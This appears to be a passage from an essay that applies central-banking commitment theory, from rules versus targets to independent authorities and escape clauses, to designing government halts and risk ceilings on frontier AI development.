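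Goodhart's law also applies here. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while hardly damaging the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but considered perplexity harder to game than most alternatives. Companies have no reason yet to worsen their published scores, because they lose nothing by scoring well. The scores' close fit with past capabilities is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work as a legal limit.

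### Rules on actions and rules on outcomes

A rule for AI developers could limit what they do, such as how much compute they use, or the outcome, such as how dangerous their systems are. Rules for central banks involve the same choice. The Taylor rule is a formula for setting the interest rate, whereas under an inflation target the bank chooses the rate itself and is judged by inflation. Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, worked out when each kind of rule is better.

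In their model a government delegates policy to a central bank that wants more inflation than the government does. The bank chooses an action μ, which is how expansionary its policy is, and inflation turns out to be

π = μ − θ,

where θ is a shock such as slack in the economy. The bank has some private information about θ before it acts. The government sees the action and the resulting inflation afterwards, but never learns what the bank knew. It can punish the bank, for example by dismissing its governor, but every punishment hurts the government too. Under either kind of rule, the best design is a threshold with the harshest punishment for crossing it.

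If the bank's bias is large enough, the best rule on its action gives it no discretion. The bank then does the same thing whatever it has learned, which wastes its information, but it never crosses the threshold, so the government never has to punish it. A rule on inflation lets the bank use its information, but when that information is poor, inflation sometimes overshoots by accident, and the government must then punish a bank that did nothing wrong. If the government forgave such accidents, a biased bank would claim every year that it had overshot by accident.

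Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shock has a standard deviation of 2, the bank wants inflation 4 points above what the government wants, and the harshest punishment adds 40 to each side's loss. The government's loss is half the squared difference between inflation and the government's preferred level, plus the expected loss from punishments. With the best threshold in each case, the model gives the following average losses.

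| Typical error in what the bank knows about the shock | Rule on the action | Rule on inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (it knows the shock exactly) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 (it knows nothing) | 2 | 5.7 |

The rule on inflation is better as long as the typical error is below about 0.9. Halac and Yared prove more generally that a rule on outcomes is better than a rule on actions if and only if the agent's information is precise enough. The rule on outcomes also compares more favorably when the agent is less biased or the available punishment is harsher.

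These conditions currently mostly favour rules on actions for frontier AI. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They are strongly biased towards continuing, and a government that severely punished a leading developer would damage its own lead in AI. A better science of evaluation or a less intense race would weaken the case for rules on actions.

Halac and Yared also find that a mixture does better than either rule alone. The government limits the action but relaxes the limit whenever the outcome is satisfactory. A central bank, for example, might follow a Taylor rule but have to meet an inflation target whenever it departs from that rule. A halt agreement could cap training compute and let a developer exceed the cap if tests showed that its models were still below a danger threshold. This would avoid some pointless halts, but the cap would still have to come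 down over time, because more efficient training would make it too loose.

### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2035 pause plan discussed earlier, lists four options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the better but more difficult ones, choosing only one of the middle two.

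| Option | Example | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains or improves frontier models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company uses its chips |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do AI research |
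| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The first three options restrict actions. The compute floors are linked to outcomes, because the government would measure capabilities and adjust the percentages as it went along. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from that 25%. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project suggests starting at around 5%, which is small enough that it would not matter much if companies misused all of it.

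The risk ceiling is at the other end of the scale, though it is an unusual outcome rule. Punishing the developer after an irreversible catastrophe would be too late, so independent assessors would have to estimate the risk beforehand. The rule therefore relies on a forecast, which, like an estimate of the output gap, can be wrong when the rule is applied. Even hindsight may not correct the forecast, since a year without a catastrophe is compatible with a monthly risk of either 1% or 0.01%.

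The project still regards a risk ceiling as the ideal if assessors could do it well. Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time early on, when models are weaker, but that time would be worth more near the end, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. The lag does slow the later stages more than the earlier ones, but only the ceiling gives a company credit for safer methods that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. However, the project expects companies to press the assessors to find little risk, and it thinks a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a particular company, whereas a limit on compute applies to everyone equally.

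### What a ceiling and a deadline require together

A government that slows its AI developers will usually promise the public that the danger will stay below some level, and promise its security officials that the delay will not hand the lead to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, concludes that whether it can keep both promises depends mainly on how productive safety research is.

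Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of losing control on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so development may take up to 18 + 12 = 30 months. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each.

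Without any safety research, the most advanced model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe almost certain within two months. Safety research has to divide this by 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety research, Gan's estimate of its productivity implies 2.9 months per halving and therefore at least 17.2 months in total. That fits into 30 months with room to spare. But if research were only half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy of any kind could keep both promises. The lowest productivity that could work, as a fraction of the estimate, is

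ln(h/c) / [g × (T + L)] = 4.05 / (0.236 × 30) = 0.57,

where h is the final hazard, c the ceiling, g the fastest monthly progress in safety at the estimated productivity, T the time that development takes at full speed and L the permitted delay.

This is a minimum, since it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan also constructs a policy that works, in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the path takes an eighth of the developer's chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the estimate. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years, and get nothing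 for the first 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan leaves the question open.

Cutting the ceiling in half raises the minimum only from 0.57 to 0.67, because it requires one more halving. If the rival could catch up in six months instead of twelve, the minimum would be 0.72. So in this example, halving the permitted delay harms the joint promise slightly more than halving the permitted danger.

All these figures depend on Gan's assumption, which nobody has tested by measurement, that a month of safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of all later danger. He derives this number from the AI Futures Project's view that a good risk ceiling could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, and he treats that ceiling as equivalent to a one-year pause. The project said it was highly uncertain and offered its figures as an example. Gan is clear that the magnitudes are judgments. His result also requires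 that lessons from early models keep protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became obsolete along the way, his policy would need research to be more productive than the estimate.

The model is more reliable for showing how different rules go wrong. Fixed compute shares produce the same dates however well safety research goes, so disappointing research raises the risk. In the example, if safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would make a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely than full speed would, because people would live for longer with dangerous models at each stage. The research lag would add 16.8 points. A risk ceiling holds the risk fixed and changes the dates instead. The resulting delay is exactly a year if Gan's estimate is right, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

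A rival deciding whether to trust such a ceiling would consider what happens if safety research disappoints. The leader would reach the end of its permitted delay with a model still above the ceiling, and would have to break one of its promises. The public cannot easily tell that assessors have become more lenient, but everyone in the government can see a rival catching up. Unless something else binds the leader, the rival should expect it to relax the ceiling.

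## Handing the decision to an independent body

A government that expects to relax its own ceiling could give the decision to people who will be less tempted to relax it. Economists call this delegation, and most rich countries use it to counter the inflation bias. Politicians appoint the head of the central bank but do not set the interest rate. The founders of a halt agreement could likewise create a halt authority with the power to stop frontier development and decide when it may resume.

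### A banker who cares less about output

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to output, than the public does. The banker keeps complete discretion. Economists call such a banker "conservative", a term unrelated here to party politics.

In the earlier example, society gives output and inflation equal weight (w = 1), with a = 1, k = 2 and shocks of variance 4. Suppose the government appoints a banker whose weight on output is only 0.3. The inflation bias, wak, now depends on the banker's weight instead of society's, so average inflation falls from 2% to 0.6%. But the banker also offsets less of each shock, so a shock of −3 lowers output by 2.3%, compared with 1.5% under a banker who shared society's weight.

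If v is the banker's weight on output, society's expected loss in this example is

½[k²v² + k² + s²(1 + v²)/(1 + v)²].

At v = 0.3 this comes to ½[0.36 + 4 + 2.58] = 3.47.

| | Average inflation | Variance of output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion with society's own weight | 2% | 1 | 5 |
| Zero-inflation rule | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Banker with an output weight of 0.3 | 0.6% | 2.4 | 3.47 |
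| Contingent rule | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Rogoff proved that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who shares society's weight already responds to shocks about right, so choosing someone slightly tougher barely worsens that response and lowers the inflation bias. A banker who ignores output is too tough, because a little concern for output would add hardly any inflation and would soften the effect of every shock on output. In the example, the best weight on output is about 0.31. It would be about 0.53 if the variance of the shocks were 16.

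The arrangement is hardest to maintain after a large shock, when nearly everyone except the banker wants more inflation. The government will then want to overrule its appointee, and some designs let it do so for a penalty fixed in advance.

### Paying the banker to keep inflation low

Another solution is to appoint a banker with ordinary preferences but change the banker's incentives. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed a contract under which the banker's reward falls by a fixed amount for each point of inflation. In the example, the right penalty is wak = 2 per point. If people expect zero inflation, a surprise of 1% would lower the banker's ordinary loss from 2 to 1, but the penalty adds 2, so the banker no longer wants to create the surprise.

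The penalty per point is the same in good years and bad, so it doesn't change how the banker responds to a shock. Society's loss is 3, as under the contingent rule. The contract also avoids that rule's worst practical problem. Nobody has to check the banker's claims about the economy, because the reward depends only on inflation, which everyone can see.

Walsh listed the limits of the simple contract in a second paper, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*. It is optimal only if the banker weighs output against inflation as society does. A sceptic might also ask why a government that cannot commit to low inflation could commit to the contract. Walsh replied that changing an institution is usually harder than changing a policy, especially if the government has to make the change in public.

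Central banks have almost never used such contracts. *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets* (Chortareas and Miller, 2000) suggests that governments dislike paying for them. In its model, a government that cares about the cost sets the penalty too low, and as much as half of the inflation bias can remain. Politics is probably a bigger obstacle. The paper quotes Donald Brash, then governor of New Zealand's central bank, on the public-relations problem of giving him "a great six-figure bonus" for low inflation while unemployment was peaking. New Zealand instead passed a law in 1989 that lets the government dismiss the governor for missing published targets. Walsh showed that a threat of dismissal can have the same effect as the contract. The government can carry out the threat because it can always find a replacement.

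Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, found that a conservative banker can still be worth having even when the government may also use a contract or an inflation target. This holds if wage-setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage agreements, because the temptation to inflate then varies from year to year and a fixed penalty cannot vary with it.

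For a halt authority, Rogoff's approach of appointing cautious officials looks much more practical than Walsh's approach of penalizing officials for bad outcomes under a contract. A contract needs an outcome that people can measure soon afterwards, and officials who wrongly let development continue might never face a penalty, because there may be nobody left to impose it.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

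The best-known evidence is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's 1993 comparison of 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3%, while New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the ranking, averaged about 8%. Independence showed no clear relation to the level or variability of growth or unemployment. The lack of a relation to variability fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, in which a conservative central banker makes output less steady. Perhaps, as McCallum and Blinder would say, the independent banks had simply stopped aiming for above-normal output and were not especially tough on inflation.

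Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries over four decades. They scored each country's law on features such as the governor's term and the government's right to borrow from the central bank. More legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, a cruder measure, how often the governor changed, tracked inflation better. A governor with a long legal term may still leave whenever the finance minister does.

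Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 such studies in 2010. They found signs that journals favoured results showing an effect of independence on inflation, but an effect remained after they corrected for this. In another 2010 paper, they allowed the effect to vary across more than 100 countries and found no general relationship. Research using newer indices again supports the case for legal independence in poorer countries. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) followed 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence.

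Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that all such correlations are misleading, because independence and low inflation have the same cause. Banks and other lenders lose from inflation, and where they are politically strong, they get both an independent central bank and a government that tolerates high interest rates. He built a measure of this opposition to inflation, and once he took it into account, independence did not help explain inflation. Wider public opinion could have the same effect, as in Germany, where people long remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Studies that follow a country over time partly answer this objection, since national attitudes usually change slowly. But many countries reformed their central banks in the 1990s, just after a decade of inflation had changed attitudes quickly.

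I think this evidence supports a modest effect at most, and Posen's point matters for AI either way.

 A halt authority would be safest in a country where voters and powerful industries already wanted one, and that country would need it least.

McCallum's *Two Fallacies* raises a different objection, that delegation only moves the commitment problem. A government tempted to create inflation will also be tempted to replace the central banker, change the law or not impose the penalty. Walsh replies that institutions are difficult to change, so how much delegation helps depends on how difficult it is to change them, which the United States has recently tested.

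### The Federal Reserve under pressure

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause". No president had tried to do so until August 2025, when Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced that he was firing Lisa Cook over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications. She denied the allegations and sued.

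On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Cook could stay in office while the case continued. The majority held that the president had to give her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also upheld the legal protection against removal without cause and said that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold. Otherwise, it reasoned, a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted. The justices did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook.

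In October Trump opened a new White House inquiry into the same allegations against Cook and called a closed hearing for 5 November (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). Her lawyer said she had no legal obligation to attend and would not take part without changes (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). On 6 November both sides asked the district court to pause the case, which The Rio Times' *USA & Canada Intelligence Brief* (2026) took as a sign that neither expected a quick answer.

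Legal protection does not guarantee that a central bank is independent in practice. Trump has spoken several times with Kevin Warsh, whom he chose to lead the Fed from May 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that earlier calls Trump revealed do not appear in the Fed's published calendars. Trump kept asking for lower rates, but the Fed raised them in September, and in early December observers expected it to do so again. So far, the Fed has remained fairly independent in practice. As Fed chair in the 1970s, Arthur Burns had much the same legal protection but still worried about obstructing a new president.

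Pressure can do harm even if it fails. Suppose there are no shocks, the banker with an output weight of 0.3 is in charge, and people see a one-in-four chance that the government will take over and set policy with its own weight of 1. They then expect 0.85% inflation instead of 0.6%. If the government doesn't take over, the banker delivers 0.66% inflation, and output falls 0.2% below normal because inflation is lower than people expected.

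### How cautious a halt authority should be

The two-state model gives a rough answer. State A's government values the income and lead from continuing at 4, so it would halt in 60% of cases, but State B holds back only if the chance that A halts is at least 75%. Suppose A hands the decision to officials who see the same evidence but value continuing at only 2.5. They halt in 75% of cases, just enough for B to hold back. A now halts against its government's preference only when the benefit of halting lies between 2.5 and 4. This lost flexibility lowers A's payoff by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.8 under the strict rule.

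So the officials should be more cautious than the founders, but not as cautious as possible. Officials who saw no value in continuing would halt every time, and A would get the same result by adopting the strict rule.

B also has to believe that the decision will stay with the officials. If B sees a 20% chance that A's government will take it back, the officials must value continuing at no more than about 2.1. At a 50% chance, the limit is 1. Above 62.5%, even officials who were certain to halt would not satisfy B. A little extra caution from the officials can therefore offset a small doubt about the authority's independence, but no amount can offset a large one.

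### Appointment, terms, budget and mandate

An American authority with the power to halt AI development could not simply copy the Fed's independence. On the day it ruled in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court also decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) summarises as letting the president remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed currently the only exception. The justices based that exception on the national banks of 1791 and 1816, and suggested that other exceptions might also need a precedent from the country's early years. There is no obvious early precedent for an official who orders companies to stop training AI models.

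Long terms would therefore do little to protect the authority's members in the United States. The law could protect their findings instead. A published finding that a model meets the trigger would start the halt automatically, and only a second published finding could end it. Firing the officials would then not restart development. The president could still appoint friendlier successors, but they would have to publish the second finding under their own names. The president could not remove the members of a treaty body, although that body would still need national governments to carry out its orders.

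Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem in appointing members than they are for central banks, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers and own their shares. The founders could require members to sell those shares and wait some years before returning to the industry, though this would put off some good candidates. B might also ask for a say in appointments, but it gains when A halts, so it would be inclined to choose people who would halt too readily.

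The Fed funds itself from its own income, and the Supreme Court counted this as one sign of its independence. A halt authority would have no such income. If Congress voted its budget every year, Congress could cripple it by withholding money. A levy on training runs would avoid that but would stop bringing in money during a halt, which would give the officials a reason to let training resume. A levy on installed chips would bring in money whether or not anyone was training.

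The officials should not write their own mandate. Walsh describes how a conservative banker who could choose her own performance measure would make it tougher than her own preferences, for the same reason that society wanted someone tougher than itself. In the example, a banker with an output weight of 0.3 would want a successor with a weight of about 0.12, who would in turn want one with a weight of about 0.06. If this continued, the eventual banker would ignore output. In the same way, officials free to choose their own trigger might end up halting at the slightest sign of danger.

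An authority that cared only about maintaining the halt would probably not last. Walsh expected a central bank that always thinks only of prices to lose its independence. The Supreme Court opinion recounts what happened to the Second Bank of the United States, where the government appointed only five of the 25 directors. Andrew Jackson attacked the bank as one he could not control, vetoed the extension of its charter in 1832 and easily won re-election. The country then went without a central bank for about 80 years. A halt authority's mandate should therefore require officials to weigh the harms of a halt and state what would end it. Walsh also wanted governments to give any instructions to the central bank in public. The same rule for a halt authority would at least let B see when A's government was pressuring the officials.

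### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had almost complete formal independence. It controlled the company and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. The outside directors held no shares, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

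Nobody had the legal power to reverse this. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. (One of the new directors was Lawrence Summers, of the study with Alesina.)

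The board was not trying to halt development. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode still shows that the board's formal power depended on the company's staff and Microsoft's computers, both of which could go elsewhere. The directors also explained so little that few people outside the company had any reason to defend them.

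A halt authority would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board in one respect, because it would need employees only to stop working, whereas the board needed them to keep working under a new chief executive. If the halt covered every developer, employees would gain nothing by moving to a rival. If it covered only one company, they could still move to another, as Microsoft invited OpenAI's employees to do in 2023.

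### Evaluators inside the companies

Any authority has to learn what is happening inside the developers. Amodei has promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic to do this. He wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models, and he has asked governments to require the same of other developers. The evaluators would have no power to stop a training run.

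Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless* offers a useful test from American law, which requires security agreements between the government and companies with foreign investors to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The White House accord fails this test because it commits AI companies only to a belief that each "should" adopt controls and audits. Embedded evaluators could make a commitment verifiable and help monitor it, but someone else would have to enforce it.

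Amodei compared these evaluators to bank supervisors, whose record is mixed. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed commissioned a review of its own supervision, and in 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reported that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said it was for criticising the bank, but the Fed denied this and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She later released secret recordings of cautious colleagues. Evaluators at an AI company would face similar pressures, and under a voluntary scheme they would also depend on the company for access.

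The AI Futures Project's proposal for a risk ceiling would give several outside assessors the same access as employees and take a weighted average of their risk estimates. The weights would be the same for every company, so the government could not give a company it disliked a harsher panel.

One assessor can still push an average up much further than down. Suppose the ceiling is 1% a month and four of five equally weighted assessors put the risk at 0.8%. If a captured fifth assessor says zero, the average drops only to 0.64%. If a hostile government has chosen the fifth and that assessor says 6%, the average jumps to 1.84% and the company has to stop. The median would be 0.8% in both cases, but it would also stay at 0.8% if the fifth assessor were honest and had noticed a danger the other four had missed.

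Capture seems more likely than abuse while developers choose and pay their own auditors, as they do under the accord. Abuse becomes the greater worry once a government can halt a company based on an estimate, particularly if the president can dismiss the officials who use it. The AI Futures Project points out that corruption is easier to catch when a rule depends on plain facts, such as how a company uses its chips. Evaluators could therefore publish such facts, and the law could set the consequences, leaving judgments of risk for cases the facts don't settle. This would protect American companies from their own government better than it would reassure B, since the project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the American government would have choosing them alone.

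## Escape clauses and votes to suspend a rule

A law that automatically starts a halt when certain facts are published will sometimes start one for no good reason. The founders can prepare for this with an escape clause, a provision that lets someone suspend a rule under stated conditions or by accepting a stated penalty. Countries on the gold standard relied on such an exception for generations, mostly without writing it down.

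### Gold, except in wartime

Under the gold standard, a country fixed the price of gold in its own currency and let anyone exchange banknotes for gold at that price, known as the parity. In the United States the price was $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933, with a long break during and after the Civil War. This kept the government from printing money freely, because people could exchange the new notes for gold.

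Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, apply Kydland's earlier theory of broken promises to the gold standard, which they interpret as a contingent rule. In a major war, a government could stop exchanging notes for gold, print money and borrow, on the understanding that it would return to gold at the old parity after the war. The duty to return made the exception useful, since people lend at lower interest rates to a government that they expect to repay them in money of full value. But governments were strongly tempted to return at a lower value, or not at all, because they already had the lenders' savings and returning at the old parity usually meant forcing prices back down after wartime inflation.

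Britain left the gold standard in 1797, after a run on its banks and amid fears of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821. The war had ended in 1815, and Bordo and Kydland count the repeated postponements after that as discretion. Falling prices hurt farmers and Birmingham manufacturers, who wanted a lower gold value for the pound, but Parliament voted in 1819 to restore the old one. Britain did much the same after the First World War, returning to gold at the old parity in 1925 after a painful deflation. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the return to gold in 1821 may have helped Britain borrow more for the First World War.

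Other countries had a mixed record. The United States suspended gold payments during the Civil War and didn't resume them until 1879, after Congress had started to withdraw the paper money, stopped, and started again. France returned to gold in 1928 with the franc at about a fifth of its pre-war value. According to *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable*, governments returned without devaluing in 24 of 38 suspensions. Investors seem to have noticed whether a country was on gold. Italy paid over 2 percentage points more than France on its long-term debt while it was off gold between 1866 and 1883, and almost nothing extra during the next decade, when it was on gold. Italy's budget had also improved, though, so the promise to pay in gold doesn't explain the whole change.

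A war is a good condition for an escape clause because everyone can see it and no government would start one just to print money. Judging when its effects are over is harder, and that judgment gave Britain discretion. Sweden made it difficult to leave the gold standard in any circumstances, since parliament had to pass the same change to the gold laws twice, with an election between the votes.

Britain also had an exception for banking panics. The Bank of England could issue only a limited quantity of notes without gold behind them. In 1847, 1857 and 1866 the government let it exceed the limit if it charged a high interest rate on its loans, at least 8% the first time and 10% later. In 1847 the announcement ended the panic before the Bank had issued any extra notes.

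### What it should cost to break a rule

Because nobody can list every emergency in advance, Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, proposed combining a simple rule that people can check with discretion for shocks too rare for anyone to have learned how to handle. Their companion paper, *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy*, shows that such a mixture can do better than either full discretion or strict adherence to the rule. A central bank could still declare an emergency every year, and the usual way to prevent this is to penalize breaking the rule.

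The earlier inflation example shows how large the penalty for breaking a rule should be. As before, a = w = 1 and k = 2. Shocks raise output by 1% in four years out of five, and a crisis reduces it by 4% in the fifth, so the shocks average zero and have a variance of 4. The bank may break a rule of zero inflation, but its governors then suffer a penalty, such as a hostile public inquiry, that harms nobody else.

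If the bank breaks the rule only in crises, people expect 0.67% inflation on average. In a crisis the bank produces 3.33% inflation, and output falls by 1.33% instead of 4%. Society's average loss is 3.33, which is lower than under the zero-inflation rule (4), full discretion (5) or Rogoff's conservative banker (3.47), and not much higher than under the ideal contingent rule (3). Breaking the rule lowers the bank's own loss by 11.1 in a crisis and by 0.69 in a normal year, so the penalty for breaking it must fall between the two.

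| Penalty | When the bank breaks the rule | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | Every year | 5 |
| 0.69 to 2.25 | Only in crises, or every year | 3.33 or 5 |
| 2.25 to 9 | Only in crises | 3.33 |
| 9 to 11.1 | Only in crises, or never | 3.33 or 4 |
| Above 11.1 | Never | 4 |

The penalty for using an escape clause must be large enough to give the rule some value, but not so large that the rule becomes as rigid as one with no escape clause. Governments seem to be aware of the danger of too large a penalty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, conclude that the penalty for going back on a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one.

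In 1992 Susanne Lohmann combined an escape clause with Rogoff's conservative banker. The government appoints the banker and can overrule her, but it incurs a fixed loss if it does. When shocks are small, she sets policy as she likes. When a shock is large enough to make overruling her worth the loss, she concedes just enough to avoid it. The government therefore never uses its power, although the power shapes policy in every severe crisis. Similarly, a halt authority that no government had ever overruled might still be letting AI development continue whenever the government wanted it strongly enough, and State B would find this hard to detect.

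In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann traces the penalty for suspending a rule to audiences, the people who would punish a government for breaking an institutional commitment. Italy's lenders were such an audience. A government that suspended a halt on AI development would face its voters and its rivals, and the voters might well approve of the suspension.

### When an exit brings on the crisis

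Two rows of the table show that the same penalty can lead to different outcomes, depending on what people expect. Suppose the penalty is 1.5. If people expect the bank to break the rule only in crises, breaking it in a normal year would gain the bank 0.69, less than the penalty. But if they expect it to break the rule every year, they build 2% inflation into their contracts, and keeping inflation at zero in a normal year would push output 1% below normal. Breaking the rule would then gain the bank 2.25, more than the penalty, so it breaks the rule every year, as people expected. Society loses 5, compared with 4 if there were no escape clause.

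Obstfeld discovered this problem in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) while studying the European Monetary System, whose members kept their exchange rates fixed but could devalue under stress. In one of his examples, the best penalty leads to a devaluation in about 13% of periods. The same penalty can also lead to two other outcomes, both much worse than a permanently fixed rate, and in the worse of them the government devalues nearly every time. Even while the government holds the rate, high expected inflation keeps wages and unemployment too high. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy at the time, where unemployment was 12% and short-term interest rates were well above those in France and Germany.

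He added that officials lack the detailed knowledge of the economy needed to set the right penalty. If the risk of a bad outcome is large, it may be best to make the penalty for leaving prohibitive.

Speculators forced Italy and Britain out of the European Monetary System's exchange-rate arrangement in September 1992. Economists still dispute whether the speculators created the crisis or only hastened devaluations that high German interest rates had made unavoidable. Most of the system's members later took the more drastic step of giving up their own currencies for the euro.

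### An exception to the halt

Suppose, in the two-state model, that the treaty lets State A skip the halt only when inspectors verify that the benefit of halting is below 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. A then halts in exactly 75% of cases, just enough for State B to hold back. The average benefit in those cases is 6.25 and the temptation to continue is still worth 4, so A's net gain is

0.75 × (6.25 − 4) = 1.69.

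That is close to A's 1.8 under full discretion and well above its 1.0 under the strict rule, and B still holds back.

All of this depends on the inspectors' ability to check A's reports. If they have to take A's word, A will report a benefit below 2.5 whenever the true figure is below 4, so it will halt only 60% of the time, and B will race as if there were no rule. Partial verification is still useful. If the inspectors wrongly accept one in three of A's false claims, A halts 70% of the time, which is not quite enough. The treaty could correct for this by lowering the limit from 2.5 to 1.75. A would again halt 75% of the time, with a net gain of 1.63.

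The benefit of a halt depends on how dangerous the model is, which is what people are least able to agree on. The founders could replace that question with one whose answer people can observe. If scientists suspected that a model had met similar problems in training, as in the hypothetical case at the start, the charter could let them repeat the test within 30 days on new problems that B's inspectors had helped to write. If the model could not solve them, the halt would end. This covers only the doubts that somebody foresaw, but doubt about whether a test result is correct is surely among the most likely.

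A rule could also let A skip the halt without giving a reason, but impose a penalty for doing so. If the penalty is 1.5, A will accept it only when the benefit of halting is below 2.5, so A halts 75% of the time and nobody has to verify anything. If the penalty is a real loss to the country, A's net gain falls to 1.31, which is still better than under the strict rule. The penalty can be smaller if it goes to B, perhaps as chips, because B then loses less when it holds back alone. If both states value the transfer equally, slightly more than 1.2 is enough.

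Obstfeld's problem returns once A faces a penalty for skipping the halt, particularly if A has several rivals. Suppose that when they race, A's temptation to continue rises from 4 to 6. With a penalty of 1.5, A would then skip the halt whenever the benefit was below 4.5 and would halt only 55% of the time. Rivals who expected A to halt 75% of the time would hold back, rivals who expected 55% would race, and either expectation would prove correct. A penalty of 3.5 would prevent the second outcome, because A would halt 75% of the time even if its rivals raced. But if they held back, A would skip the halt in only 5% of cases and lose almost all of its flexibility.

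A single rival is less likely to start racing just because it expects a race. If A can see whether B is holding back, B knows that its own restraint makes A more likely to halt, whereas an individual wage-setter has no such influence on a central bank. Secret training would remove this advantage, since A would have to act on suspicion. Company promises that lapse when competitors are careless have the same weakness as a treaty with several rivals.

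### Deficits in Europe

A charter can also make exit harder by requiring a vote. How much harder depends on what happens if the vote fails, as the European Union has learned from its budget rules.

The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 threatened euro countries with fines if they let their deficits stay above 3% of national income. Finance ministers had to vote for each step towards a fine. By 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and in November the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended putting more pressure on them. Each country could vote on the other's case but not its own, and too few ministers supported the Commission. The ministers then declared the procedure on hold. In 2004 the EU's highest court struck down that declaration but accepted that the ministers had been free not to adopt the recommendation, so they could have suspended the rule legally by doing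 nothing.

In 2011 the EU reversed the vote, so that a fine the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers (enough countries, representing enough of the population) rejects it within ten days. In the first real test, in 2016, Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, and the Commission recommended fines of zero. The change had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission still had to propose one, and it had its own political reasons not to.

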